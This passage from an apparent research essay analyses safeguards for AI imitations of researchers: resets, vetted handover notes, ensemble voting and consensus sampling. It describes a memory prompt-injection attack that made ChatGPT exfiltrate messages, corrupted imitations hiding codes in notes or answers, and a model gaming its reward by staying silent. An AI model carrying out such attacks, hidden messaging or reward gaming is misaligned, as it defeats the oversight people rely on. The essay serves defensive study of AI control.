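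Nobody knows λ for an imitation of a researcher, and it may not be constant. Drift that builds up slowly would make the first hours safer than the later ones, which favours short episodes even more than the formula implies. A single poisonous document does its damage when the imitation reads it, which could be in any hour, so a reset limits how long the damage lasts but does not prevent it.

### What people lose when they hand work over

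The research organisation Ought ran an experiment in late 2018 that gives some idea of what is lost by forgetting. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how volunteers solved programming puzzles in turns. Each player inherited a shared document and some code, worked for ten minutes and passed everything to someone who had not seen any of the previous work. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need both an idea and a working program, and each would have taken one player alone 20 to 90 minutes.

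The 103 programmers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. One person taking 90 minutes per problem could have solved 32 in that time. Goldhaber and Evans caution against this kind of comparison because they ran no solo group, the players had little practice, and the effort was spread across many problems, only 25 of which got more than five turns.

The longest chain had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but the program still had an error in one line when it reached the last player. Finding the error required understanding both the problem and the code, which nobody could do in ten minutes. A second problem received 13 attempts and ended with an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million, which the website counts as wrong.

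One of the players wrote in the discussion under the post that he sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent his entire turn reading it. He did best when a predecessor had left a job he could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also invented their own conventions. They put labels in square brackets, struck out dead ends so others could skip them, and sometimes gave up a turn to tidy the notes.

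An imitation has some advantages over these players. It inherits notes from a copy of itself, so it knows the abbreviations and would probably have organised the work the same way. It also has far more time to read, because its episode lasts eight hours rather than ten minutes. But the 41 players missed the faulty line even though they were different people. Forty-one copies of one researcher share her reading habits, so an error she tends to overlook could last even longer.

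Ought's players all had the same kind of turn and could choose whether to use it for coding or tidying. A commenter suggested telling every Nth player to only organise the material. A deployer could do this and also assign some episodes only to find errors in what earlier episodes left behind. Assigning one episode in ten to error-finding would take up 10% of the working time.

### Vetting the notes

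Handover notes are both the most useful thing an episode produces and the main way for corruption to survive a reset. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed the danger in 2024 with ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user between conversations. He used a malicious web page to plant an instruction in that memory. The memory carried the instruction into new conversations unrelated to the page, where ChatGPT sent copies of the user's messages to a server he controlled.

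A fixed form makes notes easier to check than free text. For an imitation that is analysing an experiment, it could have these fields:

- the task, in the deployer's words, which the imitation may not edit
- results, each with the file or command that produced it
- approaches that failed, and how they failed
- the next two or three jobs, each small enough to do without the full history
- doubts, including any reason to distrust the results above

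The form has no space for general advice to the next copy, because that copy could not tell whether a comment such as "The reviewers are too cautious about sample sizes" was fair or came from a corrupted imitation. Comments of that kind should go to a human, who can decide whether to change the instructions.

Theories passed to the next copy also need care. In the discussion of the relay experiment, Goldhaber mentioned *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, a study in which people improved a device one after another and could pass on only limited information. Those who received their predecessor's theory of how the device worked could do worse, possibly because they stopped experimenting too early. An imitation may be especially ready to accept an earlier copy's theory because it sounds exactly like its own thinking. The notes can keep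 theories in a separate file, which the next copy opens only after it has looked at the results.

The length of any note carried over is also worth limiting. Shulman wanted the messages between his emulated inspectors to be short and public, so that nobody could hide a code in them. A 300-word note can carry less hidden information than a ten-page one, and a reviewer is more likely to read all of it. Having someone else rewrite the note in their own words will destroy most codes that depend on exact wording.

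The approver should be someone other than the copy that wrote the note. A human is best for anything later work will depend on. For routine notes, a fresh copy of the imitation can rerun each command and check that it gives the stated result. This catches false reports, but not mistakes the researcher herself would make as both writer and approver.

According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time*, OpenAI uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT handle risk in sensitive conversations, and has scored them for relevance and factuality in more than 4,000 evaluations. These summaries are related to handover notes, and a deployer should score handover notes on the same two qualities. But a high average score can hide the rare note that carries corruption, and a relevant, accurate note can still mislead by leaving something out.

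To test directly for harmful notes, the deployer can start two fresh copies, give the notes to only one, and ask both about matters the notes should not affect. For example, notes from a chemistry analysis should not change the imitation's answer about whether to conceal a mistake from its supervisor. The deployer should also keep every past version of the notes. If it discovers in episode 60 that the notes have been corrupted since episode 48, it can restart from the notes of episode 47 and lose 13 episodes of work instead of 60. Every few weeks, it can also give a copy the original data without the notes and check whether that copy reaches the same conclusions.

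### Problems that a clean start leaves in place

Every episode begins with the faults of the starting state. If the imitation tended to flatter senior colleagues when the deployer saved it, each reset restores that tendency, even after an embarrassing incident that might have taught a person to stop.

Shulman's answer was to test copies of the saved state thoroughly before using it. Resets make these tests more informative because the copy that goes to work is identical to the copies that were tested. But if 3,000 test episodes produce no failures, the deployer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, as long as the tests resemble the real work. At 10,000 episodes a year, a 0.1% rate would still mean about ten failures.

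Resets also create a new weakness, because a copy that remembers nothing never grows wary. Suppose an outsider has a message with a 0.5% chance of talking the imitation into something harmful. A human researcher who received it for the third time would warn her colleagues, but the imitation wouldn't remember having seen it before. The outsider's chance of succeeding at least once passes 50% after 139 attempts and 99% after 1,000. The outsider can also improve the message between attempts.

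A reset imitation can't remember earlier episodes, so something outside it has to keep the record. A separate program can log every incoming message, count near-duplicates across episodes, and stop delivering them after a few. OpenAI has faced the same need with ordinary users, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates that help the model detect risk that emerges over time through subtle or changing cues. If the imitation were reset partway through such a sequence, each copy would receive only a fragment that looks harmless.

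Deployers can exploit an imitation's lack of memory between runs without meaning to. Suppose a company asks an imitation of a cautious safety researcher whether its system is ready for release, and the imitation would answer no 95% of the time. If the company dislikes the answer, rewords the question slightly and tries 20 times, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one yes. The real researcher would object by the second or third request. The deployer should number every run and report all the answers together, just as medical journals ask researchers to register a trial before they know the result.

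### The dispute over learning on the job

Resetting the imitation makes sense only if research can be done in pieces, with notes to connect them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this works for any research that has to develop new ideas. He and Cole Wyeth argued about it in the discussion of Wyeth's plan for imitating humans. They disagreed about continual learning, which *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence.

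Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, accepts that training a model to imitate a person can capture the person as she is today. But he thinks it can't capture how she would change over years of building a new field. Her learning permanently alters her brain, whereas developers freeze an imitation's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. The frozen model would have to reproduce millions of steps of another system's learning using only its temporary internal activity. In his view, the only practical way to find out the result of a large learning process is to run it, and a system that does so is no longer just an imitation.

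Byrnes argues that notes don't solve this. He imagines giving several linear algebra textbooks to a language model whose training data contained none of the subject. Each sentence relates one unfamiliar concept to another, and for every token it produces, the model has to make sense of all that material again with the same weights. A human student would also find the books unintelligible at first, but after some weeks she would have changed enough to follow them. Byrnes adds that she couldn't skip those weeks by sending her notes back to her earlier self, and an imitation that leaves handover notes for its reset self is attempting the same thing.

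Some readers disagreed. One argued that a model can write explanations suited to how it reads, try several and keep the ones that work, so that a later pass starts from a better position. He conceded that current models are bad at this but thought further training could teach it. He also pointed out that AI research may not need much new understanding, since its basic concepts are well developed and many easy improvements remain. Another reader cited recent work by the company Sakana that converts a document directly into a small adjustment to a model's weights. Byrnes replied that this was clever but fell short of what he means by continual learning.

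The OpenAI model that disproved a geometry conjecture shows that long autonomous work can produce new mathematics. It doesn't settle the dispute, because the conjecture was stated in existing concepts and Byrnes's claim is about inventing new ones. His claim also leaves a lot of room for resets. When a reader mentioned the roughly eight-hour programming tasks used to test models, Byrnes answered that someone who had already read two billion lines of code could do them without learning anything new. Eight-hour episodes on familiar kinds of work are therefore compatible with both positions, but a five-year programme to found a new field is not, if Byrnes is right.

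Suppose the deployer wants the five-year programme and adds a component that updates the weights as the imitation works. Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety relies on the system doing what the humans in its data would do, and a system that keeps learning towards some other objective may stop doing that. Byrnes gives the example of a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were kind to the ghosts. If it then keeps learning by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

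Wyeth's imitation would instead learn the way the person learns. Its training would reward only faithful imitation, including imitation of how she changes her mind. He sees no reason in principle why this should fail, and expects the technical obstacles to resemble those that language-model developers already face.

Byrnes tested this position with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose a model studies the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement from beginner to a rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level. Byrnes feels strongly that the model could not continue improving on its own to 3500, far beyond any human. Wyeth agreed that a present-day model would fail, but thought that a future imitation learner could succeed if it had a chess simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero did. Wyeth thereby concedes part of Byrnes's point,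 since the imitation would have to redo most of the learning.

Byrnes then asked why Wyeth needed the rest of his plan if such an imitation were possible, since one could instead run a million copies at a hundred times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do, because nobody has lived that long. So even Wyeth, who defends imitations that learn, has a reason to limit how long they run.

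A deployer who accepts either view has to choose what passes from one episode to the next. A person can read and edit handover notes, but they may be too shallow for difficult work. Updated weights may hold real understanding, but nobody can read them line by line. Shulman's snapshots suggest a compromise, in which the imitation studies a new subject for a limited period. The deployer then saves the result, tests it as if it were a new imitation, and resets to it from then on. Earlier test results don't apply to the saved version, and each round of study weakens the claim that the system is still an imitation of the researcher.

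The most conservative option leaves the learning to the human. The real researcher spends a month on the new subject while software records her work, and the developer trains the next starting state on the enlarged record. This preserves Cohen and Hutter's argument as well as any option can. But the imitation then gains new understanding only as fast as one person can acquire it, which is too slow for a deployer who wants research at fifty times human speed.

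### Resets judged against the six functions

Resets work best for removal, because they end a corrupted copy's influence on a fixed date, much as the end of a term does for a member of a grant panel. But a reset brings back the same researcher, while the panel appoints someone new, so a reset removes the effects of the episode and leaves all her original faults.

Test results for a saved state apply to every copy that starts from it, which also helps with selection. By contrast, an employer who hires a person on their track record takes the risk that the person has changed.

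How resetting affects later explanation depends on what the deployer keeps. If the deployer deletes each copy, nobody can ask the copy that produced a result why it excluded three samples, and a fresh copy can only guess at the reasons. If the deployer archives each copy's final state, a reviewer can restart that copy months later and question it, although its explanation may still be wrong.

Colleagues often notice trouble by comparing someone's behaviour this month with last month's, but resets prevent this because no copy lasts long enough. Resets also help detection, because the deployer can rerun an episode from the same starting point, which no laboratory can do with a person, and investigate any large difference between the results.

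Resets don't replace deterrence and may remove what remains of it, since a copy that expects no further projects has nothing to lose by faking the results of its current one. The deployer has to compensate with extra checking. Resets also don't provide redress, though numbered episodes and saved notes make it easier to find the results that a corrupted copy worked on.

Under the standard for compensating controls, a substitute must also add something to what the deployer already had to do. A plain reset may not meet this requirement. Most language models recall nothing from earlier conversations unless someone gives them a memory, so the deployer of a prompted imitation gets no credit for starting each conversation blank. The deployer can claim credit for an episode length that it has tested and for notes that someone other than their author has checked.

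## Combining the answers of several imitated people

Resetting an imitation brings back the same researcher with the same blind spots. Another researcher probably has different ones, so a deployer can combine the answers of several imitated people. Such a group is called an ensemble, and it has some of the benefits of a human committee.

For now, suppose that members fail independently, so that one member's failure makes another's no more likely. People who trained together may well not fail independently, so a deployer has to test for independence before relying on the figures below.

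### Voting among three members

If each member independently gives a bad answer 1% of the time, the chance that at least two out of three do so is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. With five members, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.001%.

Voting matters most when work has many steps. A project that needs ten decisions, any of which can ruin it, fails 9.6% of the time if one imitation makes them all. If three imitations vote on every decision, it fails 0.3% of the time. If they each complete the project separately and vote only on the results, it fails 2.6% of the time, because each imitation has had ten chances to go wrong before the vote.

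The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described this problem in 2016. He hoped to build a capable system out of many decisions by weaker ones and saw that errors would pile up with every layer. His remedy, reliability amplification, has four steps:

1. Draw three agents at random from the available supply.
2. Let them talk for a while, after which each proposes an action.
3. Each agent approves whichever of the three proposals it finds acceptable.
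4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If two of the three agents are bad, they will win, but when each agent has a 1% failure rate, that happens only 0.03% of the time. A single bad agent is more common, occurring about 2.9% of the time. If the two good agents can't tell which proposal is bad, they approve all three, and the random pick selects the bad one a third of the time. The overall failure rate is then about 1%, the same as without the discussion. If the good agents recognise the bad proposal in four cases out of five, the rate falls to about 0.2%.

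The method therefore depends on good members recognising good answers. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. Unless the agents with good answers can agree that those answers are good, no voting rule gets the failure rate below 1%. Researchers can also fail to agree in this way, as when two statisticians from rival schools each regard the other's method as a mistake.

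The members' abilities also have to be roughly equal. In a discussion between two humans and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably get its way. Even if the humans reject its proposal, it can back the worse of theirs, which raises the chance of a failure too subtle for them to foresee. An ensemble with one imitation built from ten years of recordings and two built from a handful of papers has a milder form of this problem, because its best-informed member will win most arguments, even when it is wrong.

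Long projects are harder because a good first step may make sense only as part of a plan. Suppose three imitations each have a different strategy for proving a theorem, and the vote selects the opening move of one strategy. If the imitation that proposed it later fails, the others can't continue, so the ensemble is no more reliable than that one imitation. Christiano proposes that the members develop a joint plan that any of them could continue. He would also accept plans shared by pairs, if the third member could arbitrate when one of the pair failed. To test a joint plan, a deployer can give it to a randomly chosen member and ask that member to do the next step without help.

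Discussion takes time. If three imitations spend two hours of an eight-hour episode arguing, the deployer pays for 24 hours of work and gets one answer, which each imitation had only six hours to think about.

Voting also raises the failure rate on questions that members usually get wrong. If each member has a 60% chance of failing on a question, a majority of three fails 65% of the time. Voting protects against occasional lapses. Christiano treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem.

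### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

A simple vote counts matching answers, but free-text answers rarely match. If two researchers agree completely about what to do, but each picks at random from the same thousand wordings, their answers will match once in a thousand attempts on average.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid this by asking how likely each member was to produce a given answer. An answer that several members could easily have given is safer than one that only a single member would give. Their rule needs three numbers: the number of members k, the number s that the deployer believes are safe, and the number of attempts R. It works as follows:

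1. Pick a member at random and have it write an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k members would have written exactly that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k.
4. Accept the answer with a probability equal to that ratio. Otherwise, start again.
5. After R failed attempts, abstain. The deployer can then pass the question to a human.

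A language model writes one token at a time and gives each a probability, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. The deployer needs access to these probabilities, which rules out any service that returns only text. The probability of an answer is also hard to compute for imitations that reason at length first, because it is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to that answer.

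For any set of unsafe answers, the rule guarantees that the ensemble's chance of giving one of them is at most R times the average chance among the s safest members. Nobody has to define the set in advance. The bound holds for every question, even if an attacker controls all the other members. It doesn't require members to fail independently, but the deployer's confidence that s members are safe does depend on independence. For example, if each of three members is independently corrupted 1% of the time, at least two are sound 99.97% of the time.

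Kalai and colleagues address faults that no inspection can find, such as a secret message encoded in ordinary text. They prove that the unsafe members can influence an answer by no more than log₂(R + 1) bits, which is two bits when R is 3. That would severely limit what a corrupted imitation could hide in one set of handover notes. But the limit applies to each answer separately, so a thousand answers could carry 2,000 bits.

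### A worked example

Suppose three imitations, A, B and C, must decide what to do about some odd measurements. A and B are sound, but C is corrupted and is trying to get rid of them. The deployer sets s to 2.

| Answer | A | B | C | Average of two lowest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the experiment | 60% | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 38.3% | 72% |
| Recalibrate the instrument | 39% | 49% | 5% | 22% | 31% | 71% |
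| Drop the odd measurements | 1% | 1% | 90% | 1% | 30.7% | 3% |

A deployer who picked a member at random and followed its advice would drop the measurements 30.7% of the time. Under consensus sampling, C's most likely answer is drawn just as often but is almost never accepted, because A and B rarely give it.

The averages of the two lowest probabilities add up to 50.5%, a total that Kalai and colleagues call Z. Z is the chance that any one attempt succeeds, so with R attempts the ensemble abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. With one attempt, it abstains 49.5% of the time. With three, it abstains 12% of the time and drops the measurements 1.7% of the time, which is within the guaranteed limit of 3%.

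A plain majority vote does nearly as well here, where there are only three possible answers. If the deployer holds up to three votes, with a new answer from each member every time, the ensemble drops the measurements 2.9% of the time and fails to reach a majority 8.6% of the time. The more complex method becomes worthwhile when there are too many possible answers for members to match each other by chance.

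### When sound members have too little in common

Consensus sampling needs safe members to give similar probabilities to the same answers. The overlap between two members measures this similarity by adding up, over all possible answers, the lower of their two probabilities. It ranges from 0, for members who would never give the same answer, to 1, for identical members. Kalai and colleagues show that with three members, two of them safe, an overlap of 0.2 keeps the probability of abstention below 0.9^R.

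Small differences in habit can greatly reduce the overlap in a long text. Suppose one imitation puts a comma before "and" in 60% of its lists and another does so in 40%. If each list is an independent choice, their overlap on this habit is 80% after one list, 53% after ten and about 4% after a hundred. At 4%, the deployer might need about 31 attempts to get an answer half the time, and the guarantee would then allow 31 times the safe members' average risk. If each imitation instead sticks to whichever style it uses first, the overlap stays at 80%. However, Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models had very little overlap even when developers had trained them by identical methods.

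The paper's experiments avoid this problem. In the first, three sources produced strings of 64 random bits, and one source hid a message of up to 16 bits in its strings. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages most strongly, because the safe sources would seldom produce them by chance.

The second experiment used an image generator and 30 prompts, such as a horse running through a meadow. One of three sources invisibly hid a made-up credit card number in each of its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have returned such a picture a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. It abstained on 37% of the prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

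With only thirty prompts, the true rate of bad pictures could be as high as 12%. The set-up was also very favourable, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in calling it a sanity check. Both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, as no two researchers would. The bad source gave probability 1 to its own picture and 0 to everything else. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works when sources overlap, but it provides no evidence that imitations of different people would overlap.

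Kalai and colleagues suggest ways to increase overlap. Yes-or-no questions produce plenty of overlap, as do questions with tightly specified answers, such as a chemical formula. For longer answers, several powerful models could each give a short hint to a small, trusted model that writes the text. In an ensemble of imitated researchers, each could choose the next experiment from a list, and a simple program could turn the accepted choice into instructions for the laboratory.

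### A variant that always answers

Abstention is inconvenient, and *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, reliable consensus sampling, that eliminates it. The program stores every rejected answer. If all R attempts fail, it takes the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. It then adds up the k − s highest probabilities that members gave each of these answers and returns the answer with the largest total.

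In the reported tests, safe models supplied 83% of the variant's final answers, compared with 20% under the original rule. When the unsafe models colluded, the figures were 68% and 1%. However, this measure counts every abstention against the original rule, which abstained 72% of the time in the first test and 83% in the second. If unsafe models supplied all the remaining answers, they accounted for about 8% of outcomes under the original rule and 17% under the variant, or 16% and 32% with collusion, so the variant roughly doubled the number of answers from unsafe models. The unsafe models were simulated, and answers from safe models may still be unsafe.

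In the worked example, most of the answers rejected after three failed attempts are likely to be C's, since answers from A and B usually pass. The last step then favours the answer that any single imitation supports most strongly, and C gives dropping the measurements a probability of 90%. In this situation, the variant drops them about 65% of the time. The variant never has to ask a human, but it raises the overall chance of losing the data from 1.7% to 9.6%.

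The variant's safety proof adds the risk from this final phase to the original limit and treats that risk as negligible, because the chance of reaching the phase shrinks exponentially as R grows. But the variant reaches the phase exactly when the original rule would abstain, and that rule abstained most of the time in the tests.

One part of the proposal is useful with either rule. If someone later discovers that an answer was unsafe, the program identifies the member that gave that answer the highest probability and excludes that member from similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the members it identified were unsafe. The deployer can therefore remove one member from those tasks and keep using the others.

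### Several models of one person

An ensemble can also consist of different models of a single researcher. Recordings of her work never determine exactly how she would behave, so many models of her remain plausible. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an imitator that acts only as far as all the plausible models agree and otherwise asks the real person.

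The imitator ranks the models by weight, which is the probability of each model given what the person has done so far. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any kept model assigns. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of asking for help.

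For example, four models of a researcher might have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α at 0.05, the imitator keeps the first three, which give probabilities of 70%, 60% and 20% that she would start an experiment today rather than wait. The imitator starts it with probability 20%, waits with probability 30% and asks her with probability 50%. If α were 0.1, the third model would drop out and the chance of asking would fall to 10%, so a smaller α makes the imitator more cautious and interrupts the researcher more often.

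Taking the minimum also blocks a way of exploiting an ordinary imitation. A careful predictor can't rule out strange behaviour that the person would never show, so it gives such behaviour a small probability, and another system that searches for high-scoring actions may then find it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a language model that played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Training was restricted to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but it still learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher got silent replies, which earned a neutral score. A deployer that generates many answers from an imitation and keeps the highest-scoring one runs the same kind of risk. The minimum rule prevents an action if even one plausible model gives it no probability.

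Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove three main results. Call the starting weight of the true model w, and the number of possible actions |A|.

- With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model never drops out of the set that the imitator keeps.
- If θ is the chance of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12). This sum is finite, so asking becomes rarer and rarer.
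- If the person would be extremely unlikely to cause some event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too, as long as the true model stays in the set. The event can be any disaster, and nobody has to specify it beforehand.

These results are much weaker numerically than their wording suggests. With two actions, w at 0.1 and α at 0.001, the true model stays in the set with 99% probability, but the limit on the sum of θ³ is about 500 billion. An imitator could ask for help half the time for four trillion steps without exceeding it. With the same settings, the limit on disasters is useful only if the person's own chance of causing one has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

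The imitator does far better in their toy example, where a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation at only about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations. That rate would still overburden a researcher whose imitation worked fifty times faster than she did. If she needed her usual time for each decision, answering would take twice her working hours, although the burden would lighten as the imitation learned.

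Recording the person beforehand reduces the number of early questions. When half of the models confidently expect one action and the other half expect a different one, seeing her choice nearly doubles the weight of the true model. Twenty such observations could raise that weight from one in a million to about one half.

The theorems also rest on strong assumptions. One of the models has to be exactly right, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many real settings. Somebody has to estimate w to choose α. The world must respond the same way whether the person or the imitator acts, but a collaborator may treat a request differently if they know it came from a machine. Nobody can run the general version, because it would have to track far too many models.

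An ensemble of a few trained networks is the obvious approximation. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant possibility. Five networks trained on the same recordings may all miss the one possibility that would have led to a different answer.

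### Why an imitation may have to keep asking

It isn't safe in general for an imitation to ask fewer and fewer questions as it learns, though a deployer would like it to. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) studies an agent that faces a series of situations and can ask a mentor what to do in each. The paper shows that in the worst case, if the share of situations the agent asks about shrinks towards zero, the probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even if the mentor never makes a mistake.

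The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has one right action out of two, and the agent can't infer the right action in one section from the others. An agent that asks rarely will have no information about most sections and will guess wrong half the time. No single wrong guess is very dangerous, but the danger accumulates. An agent that asks about one situation in 100 has about a 68% chance of eventually causing a catastrophe in a world designed to be hard for it. For an agent that asks about one in 1,000, the chance is about 98%.

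The result is consistent with the imitator that asks questions less and less often. With 100,000 unrelated sections, there are 2^100,000 possible mentors, so the true mentor's starting weight, w, is tiny. Because the limit on questions contains 1/w, it is so large that the imitator could keep asking for longer than anyone would run it.

The agent can safely phase out asking its mentor for help under two conditions. The mentor's behaviour has to be simple enough for a standard learning algorithm to learn, and advice about one situation has to remain nearly as good in similar ones. For example, if a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, a 3.1 mm spot is probably harmless too. The agent then follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks for help whenever a situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the proposed action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics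 via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same rule, and also allows the danger to represent total irreversible damage instead of the chance of one catastrophe. That fits research better, since a laboratory is more likely to lose samples and credibility gradually than to suffer a single disaster.

How quickly the agent's questions become rarer depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If it takes n numbers, Plaut and colleagues' upper limit on the number of questions over T steps grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). For a million steps, ignoring constants and other factors, that is about 10% of the steps when n is 1 and 72% when n is 10. Ten numbers would hardly be enough to describe the state of a research project. The agent also has to recognise which situations are similar, and Plaut and colleagues leave open whether existing methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs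 do this well enough.

### Choosing a rule for research

| Rule | Cost of one answer | When members disagree | Best use in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One answer from each member | No result if there is no majority | Choices from a short list |
| Reliability amplification | Three members' work and their discussion | Picks among the most approved proposals | Open questions whose answers members can judge |
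| Consensus sampling | Up to R answers, each scored by every member | Abstains more often | Short or tightly specified answers |
| Reliable consensus sampling | The same, with a final ranking if all attempts fail | Always answers | Low-stakes choices that can't wait |
| Imitator that asks | Many models of one person, and that person's time | Asks the imitated person | Frequent, similar decisions |

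Reliability amplification suits open-ended research best, because members judge a proposal's meaning rather than its wording. It is also the only one of these rules that gives a reviewer a record of arguments. But its guarantee is the weakest, because it depends entirely on how well the members recognise bad proposals. A deployer can measure this by planting bad proposals. Consensus sampling and the asking imitator are backed by theorems but need overlap or agreement, which is rare in long scientific texts.

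Requiring agreement is a particular problem in research, where the best idea may be one that only a single person would have. Suppose one of three imitated chemists would propose an unusual synthesis 30% of the time and the other two never would. With s at 2, the two lowest probabilities are both zero, so consensus sampling always rejects the proposal. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because the rule cannot distinguish a lone genius from a lone saboteur.

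A deployer can avoid much of the loss by letting members develop ideas separately and then vote on what to do with them. The chemist's imitation writes up its synthesis without interference, and the ensemble then chooses from a fixed set of options, such as running it at small scale, running it in full or referring it to a human. The other members only have to judge the idea, not come up with it.

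The deployer also needs enough people to handle the questions that the ensemble declines to answer. At the 12% abstention rate in the worked example, only about 27% of projects with ten decisions would finish without human help. An ensemble that made 1,000 decisions a day would refer about 120 of them to people. If nobody has time for these, someone will be tempted to raise R or switch to a rule that always answers, and either change increases the risk that the ensemble was meant to reduce.

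## Testing whether the imitated people fail independently

A vote among imitations of three people should beat a vote among three copies of one, because different people overlook different things. A chemist who rarely thinks about contamination might be paired with one who once lost a year's work to it and now checks for it first. But voting achieves its low failure rates only if the members fail independently, which different habits don't guarantee.

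Imitations can have a lot in common even when the people they imitate don't. A developer will often build all three on the same base model, the general language model that it then prompts or trains to act as each person. Even if it uses three base models, their training data overlap. The people may also belong to one profession and have learned the same shortcuts from the same textbooks. The imitations then receive the same question and read the same documents. Any of these can lead to a common-cause failure, in which several imitations fail at once from the same cause.

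### What shared failures do to a vote

Suppose each of three members still fails 1% of the time, but a fifth of those failures are shared by all three. All three then fail together 0.2% of the time. Each member also fails independently 0.8% of the time, so at least two fail that way in about 3 × 0.008², or 0.02%, of cases. The vote therefore fails in about 0.22% of cases, roughly seven times the 0.03% that full independence would give.

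| Share of failures in common | A vote of three fails | A vote of five fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

Adding members removes only the failures that are not shared. If one fifth of failures are shared, going from three members to five barely helps, and even a hundred members would fail 0.2% of the time. With three members, a project with ten voted decisions fails 2.2% of the time, instead of 0.3% if the members failed independently. A single imitation would fail 9.6% of the time, so a partly dependent ensemble can still be worth having, but the deployer can't claim the failure rates of an independent one.

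### When a second opinion counts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when agreement between experts is evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman calls them "merely his clones" and argues that a novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from theirs, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

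Goldman's test for any second expert is whether, given that the first expert believes a claim, she is more likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false. Her agreement counts if she passes; otherwise she is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and her agreement adds nothing.

In odds form, with X and Y for the two experts' endorsements of a claim H, the calculation is:

odds after both = odds before × P(X | H)/P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H)/P(Y | X and not H)

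If a claim has even odds of being true, an endorsement from an expert who is right 80% of the time multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, making the claim 80% likely. An endorsement from an independent, equally accurate second expert multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second expert agrees with the first 85% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, the second endorsement multiplies the odds by only 0.85/0.6, or about 1.4, and the claim becomes 85% likely. An endorsement from an exact copy of the first expert multiplies the odds by 1, so the claim stays at 80%.

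The expert whose agreement raises the claim's probability from 80% to only 85% is right 76% of the time. If she were independent, her agreement would have raised it to 93%. Testing her accuracy alone would not reveal that she depends on the other experts. Her disagreement tells us more than her agreement, since it would lower the probability from 80% to 60%. When the members of an ensemble partly depend on each other, a deployer should give more attention to a dissent than to further agreement.

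Occasional disagreement doesn't prove independence either. If an imitation endorses another's conclusions 80% of the time, whether or not they are true, its endorsement is no evidence that a conclusion is true.

Goldman describes two ways for a second expert to pass the test. She can reach her belief without relying on the first expert, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or she can listen to the first expert's reasons, look for objections he missed, and agree only after answering them. The deployer can arrange the first by giving two imitations different halves of the data, and the second by asking one imitation to attack the other's argument before voting. If both simply read the same flawed paper, the second imitation's agreement adds no evidence.

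A bias can also affect a whole discipline. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An ensemble of three people who spent their careers on company funding might lean the same way even if none of them had influenced the others.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. If a follower chose her leader after comparing several, her choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable, so her agreement counts for something. This matters less for imitations, because they don't choose whom they imitate.

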